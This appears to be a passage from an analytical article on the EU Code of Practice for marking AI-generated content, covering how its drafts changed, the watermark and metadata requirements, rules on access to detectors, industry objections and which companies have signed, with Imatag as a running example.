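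Fritz does not mention Imatag but discusses companies like it. During consultations on the study, participants pointed out that an industry had been selling watermarks for more than 25 years. Fritz replied that, according to current understanding, these products lack the required robustness, and that nobody can determine exactly how useful they are because there are no larger studies that include them. He cites no test to support his claim about robustness, and the lack of larger studies makes it hard to know how much weight to give that claim.

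One gap he identified was the lack of a common benchmark. *WARP* (2026) has since introduced one that measures image quality and tests whether a detector can still read each mark after a range of attacks. But nobody outside Imatag appears to have published a test of lamark or BZH, on this benchmark or any other. The evidence for how well the product Imatag sells performs therefore comes from the company's own graphs from January 2024.

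## How far do the EU rules require what Imatag recommends?

The Code of Practice comes close to Imatag's main recommendation. A company that signs the Code must normally attach digitally signed metadata to its generator's images and put an invisible watermark in the pixels. But the final Code does not require the watermark to lead back to the metadata. An earlier draft did require this link, which is central to Imatag's argument. Companies that have not signed the Code may comply with Article 50 in other ways.

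### From the first draft to the final text

Six independent experts led the drafting of the code, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues proposed in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (December 2025) that signatories mark their output in several layers, one of them an invisible watermark. Both revisions kept that requirement but changed many of the provisions around it.

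| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible watermark | Required | Required, except on very short text | Normally required, except on text under 200 tokens |
| Link from watermark to metadata | Optional | Required for images, audio and video | Not required |
| Second watermark that anyone can read | Not mentioned | Required for images, audio and video | One of several ways to make detectors interoperable |
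| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Watermark built into openly released models | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Outside suppliers of watermarks | Allowed if they commit to showing compliance | Allowed only if they have joined the Code and shown compliance | Allowed without joining |

The March version came closest to Imatag's position. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) added a second watermark that would name the provider of the detection tool and carry an identifier for the metadata, much like C2PA's soft binding. The drafters conceded that a mark anyone can read offers no security guarantees, and they exempted it from having to withstand deliberate attacks.

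In June they made the public mark optional and dropped the identifier. A signatory can now put a credential and an unrelated watermark on the same image, so the watermark doesn't have to help anyone recover a lost credential.

The final text of the Code also helped Imatag by letting signatories buy watermarking from any specialist, though they remain responsible for whether the marks comply. Under the March draft, signatories could not have used Imatag's watermark unless Imatag had joined the Code, which it has not done.

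### The final measures

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, uses "will" for measures that signatories must take, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Both main layers are among the measures signatories must take. They apply to images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, as long as no single technique meets all four legal criteria.

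Under measure 1.1.1, the metadata must state whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature and, if the time is available to the system, a timestamp. Signatories must follow an established standard. The Code does not name one, but C2PA is an obvious candidate. The Code encourages signatories to add the names of the AI system and its provider, but not information that could compromise someone's privacy.

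Measure 1.1.2 requires the invisible watermark. The generator can add it while making the picture, as in Imatag's SDXL Turbo demonstration, or software can add it afterwards, as with lamark. The Code does not require a particular algorithm or a minimum message length, so a zero-bit watermark appears to be enough if its detector can show that the content came from the signatory's system.

Fingerprinting and logging, under measure 1.1.3, are optional extras. A signatory cannot rely on either alone.

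The Code relaxes the two-layer rule in a few cases:

- **Free-form text**, such as a chatbot's reply, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough.
- **Text under 200 tokens** is exempt from watermarking because current methods are too unreliable at that length. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) puts this at about 150 words.
- **Closed physical products** need only one layer if their output is mainly instructive and technical measures keep it inside the product. A machine that draws repair diagrams on its own screen might qualify if users could not export or capture them.

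So the Code relies most on watermarks for chatbot text, where they are the only required layer. For images, which are Imatag's main business, it treats watermarks as a complement to signed metadata.

Under Measure 1.2, if someone uploads a picture to a signatory's AI editor, the editor must keep the picture's existing metadata markings where technically feasible. Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata markings, although for open-source systems a notice about good practice is enough. The December draft covered every detectable mark on uploaded material, but the final version covers only metadata. The measure therefore does not require an AI editor to preserve the identifier that Imatag hides in an AFP photograph.

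Measure 4.2 of the Code requires signatories to test their marks before they put a generator on the market and regularly afterwards. The Code lists changes to consider, including compression, cropping, rotation, mirroring, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also assess deliberate attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto other content. They may use a supplier's test results, and may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

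The Code requires low error rates but gives no figure, so a signatory could in principle argue for a false-positive threshold far looser than the one in a trillion that Imatag used as its strict standard. Imatag's published results would not be enough for a customer either, because they cover brightness, cropping, resizing and compression, but not rotation, printing or forgery.

### Can a provider comply without a watermark?

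Providers can in principle decline to sign the Code without breaching the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Those that have not signed must show by other adequate means that they comply with Article 50. They may have to carry out a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code, and may receive more requests for information from the authorities.

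A provider could sign its metadata and store a fingerprint of every image instead of adding a watermark. After the social media site strips the metadata from the picture of the flooded street, a visitor could upload the picture to the provider's website and find a match. The provider would have to persuade the authorities that the matching was reliable and that other companies' tools could use it. It would also have to keep a record of every image its customers made. Showing compliance this way would be harder than following the Code, but the Act does not rule it out.

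Even a signatory may eventually use a single technique if it can prove the technique performs at least as well on all four criteria. Until recognised benchmarks exist, it may rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities can review. In March the drafters would have accepted only independently verified benchmarks.

The Commission's guidelines do not rule out these options. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. Paul, Weiss describe the guidelines as non-binding and their technical advice as very high level. The firm reads them as saying that no single technique currently meets the Act's standards, so providers need several layers. That makes relying on metadata alone risky, but it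 does not require providers to buy a particular kind of second layer.

The guidelines also narrow the range of content that must be marked. They count minor cropping and file format conversion as standard editing, which needs no mark, and they exempt communications between machines. For example, a photo agency's software would not have to mark a picture as AI-manipulated just because an AI tool had trimmed its edges.

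### Who gets to use the detector?

Imatag advises companies to control access to their detectors because open detectors help attackers. The Code requires much wider access than that advice suggests, but it leaves signatories some ways to protect the watermark's secret.

If the general public may see a generator's images, signatories must offer the public a detector. They may restrict the detector to a smaller group only if safeguards keep the images within that group. The basic service must be free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge individual users for very large numbers of requests if the detector is expensive to run. But regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups always get free and unlimited access.

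A signatory can publish a specification, release software or run an online service. An online service is usually the safest option for an invisible watermark because the key never leaves the provider's server. Imatag chose this option for its full BZH detector.

Attackers can still use an online service to learn how to remove a mark. They can alter a marked picture slightly, submit it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require good cybersecurity practice wherever uncontrolled access could compromise a mark, and encourage limits on how many requests a user can make. These limits cannot apply to the groups with unlimited access, so an attacker could avoid them by posing as a researcher. Signatories will therefore have to check the identity of anyone who requests unlimited access.

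The service must delete uploaded content immediately after the check. It must also report, where technically feasible, whether the result came from metadata, a watermark or another technique. This matters to the user because a missing metadata credential and a missing watermark are different kinds of evidence.

The visitor also has to know which company's detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions:

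- a standard method for sending a query to the right detector and interpreting the answer
- a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join
- another solution that works comparably well

A signpost need not expose the main watermark. Anyone can read the signpost, but it shows only where to send the picture, and the key to the main watermark stays on the provider's server. Erasing the signpost would make the picture harder to check but would not remove the main watermark. A forged signpost could still send people to the wrong detector. The Code requires safeguards against misuse and a solution that does not make other watermarks less robust, but it leaves the engineering to the signatories.

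Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, restricts access to watermark detection much more tightly for text. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection is available to eligible organisations such as regulators, media, researchers and EU civil society groups, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, wrote in August that Anthropic had released no detector, but Anthropic's page shows that it offers a restricted service, which it plans to expand.

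The Code allows this restriction because text watermarks are less reliable and could mislead ordinary users. The exception lasts only until better text detectors become standard, and it does not cover image watermarks. A company that used Imatag's watermark in a public image generator could not cite Anthropic's arrangement as a reason to deny the public access to its detector.

### Objections to the rules

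Before the Commission finalised the guidelines, the Business Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and other industry groups asked it to make them simpler and less prescriptive. They argued that authorities should judge compliance by what the Act clearly requires, not by suggestions that go further. They warned that the guidelines and the Code together could promote overregulation, and asked for enough time to comply.

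The European Commission replies that the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. That is legally true, but a provider that must explain every departure from the Code will feel some pressure to follow it. Paul, Weiss also consider that the duty to offer a detection mechanism goes beyond the express marking obligations in Article 50(2). This objection seems weak against the basic requirement to have a detector, since the Act requires output to be "detectable". It is stronger against details such as unlimited free access for certain groups, which the Act does not mention.

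The drafters reduced the burden between December and June. They made fingerprinting optional, dropped the requirement for a second watermark and gave signatories until February to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Smaller companies can rely on marks and test results from the developer of the model they use. These changes answer part of the complaint about cost, but the public will have to wait longer for an easy way to check pictures.

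Another objection is that watermarks mark too much text. Stan points out that Claude's watermark appears even on text that Claude has only proofread, although the Act exempts grammar correction. A watermark that the model adds to all its output cannot show whether the model wrote the text or only corrected it. The Act does not forbid extra marking, and Anthropic tells readers that a mark means only that Claude may have processed the text. Still, someone who sees "AI detected" on their own proofread letter may reasonably find the result misleading. This problem could spread because the Code encourages developers to watermark at the model level.

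A more basic problem is that text watermarks can be unreliable. Search Engine Journal describes 2025 research in which a paraphrasing attack almost completely defeated seven recent text watermarks for $0.88 per million tokens. The researchers did not test Claude's watermark. Under the Code, a text mark should survive ordinary changes, including paraphrasing, but only as far as technically feasible. If the watermark fails, free-form text may have no second layer of marking, whereas images normally also carry metadata, at least until a site removes it.

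### Who marks images, and with whose watermark?

Few image generators met the two-layer standard before the duty applied. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, a 2025 study, examined 50 widely used image generators. The researchers created at least two images with each, read the documentation and any available code, and ran the detection tools they could find. They reported that 19 systems, or 38%, used some form of machine-readable marking.

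The abstract calls this marking "adequate", but the detailed results suggest a lower standard. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both. Five of the eight watermarked only some of the images. The researchers could test for only two kinds of invisible watermark, so they may have missed undocumented ones with no public detector. The figures show how far the industry had to go when the study was done, but they don't measure current compliance.

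About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, promising to follow it. The November list had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. Those 103 include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Adobe, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and xAI, whose generators were all in the 50-system study, are not on the list. They still have to comply with Article 50, but can choose other means.

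The largest signatories are unlikely to become Imatag's customers. Google has SynthID, and Microsoft already puts an invisible watermark in images from Paint. Meta says it uses its own invisible watermark, though according to the 2025 study, Meta had not shared the detection model. Companies without their own technique can use Google's. OpenAI uses SynthID on images, and Anthropic has said that Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Search Engine Journal.

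Demand may be higher among smaller companies. In the study, eight of the ten companies that used their own models in their own generators had some kind of marking, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of those 40 relied on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, and their images often lacked the developer's watermark. A company whose images lack that watermark needs to restore it, build its own or buy one.

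But smaller companies may not need to buy a watermark, because the Code encourages model developers to supply a mark and a detector with the model. An outside supplier would have to offer something better, or serve companies whose model comes without a suitable mark. It would also need to run a free public detector, or help its customer run one, and make the detector work with other companies' systems by February. Imatag has experience with online detection, but the partners it announced in 2026, Pixray and ImageRights, deal with the use of photographs, not with AI image generators.
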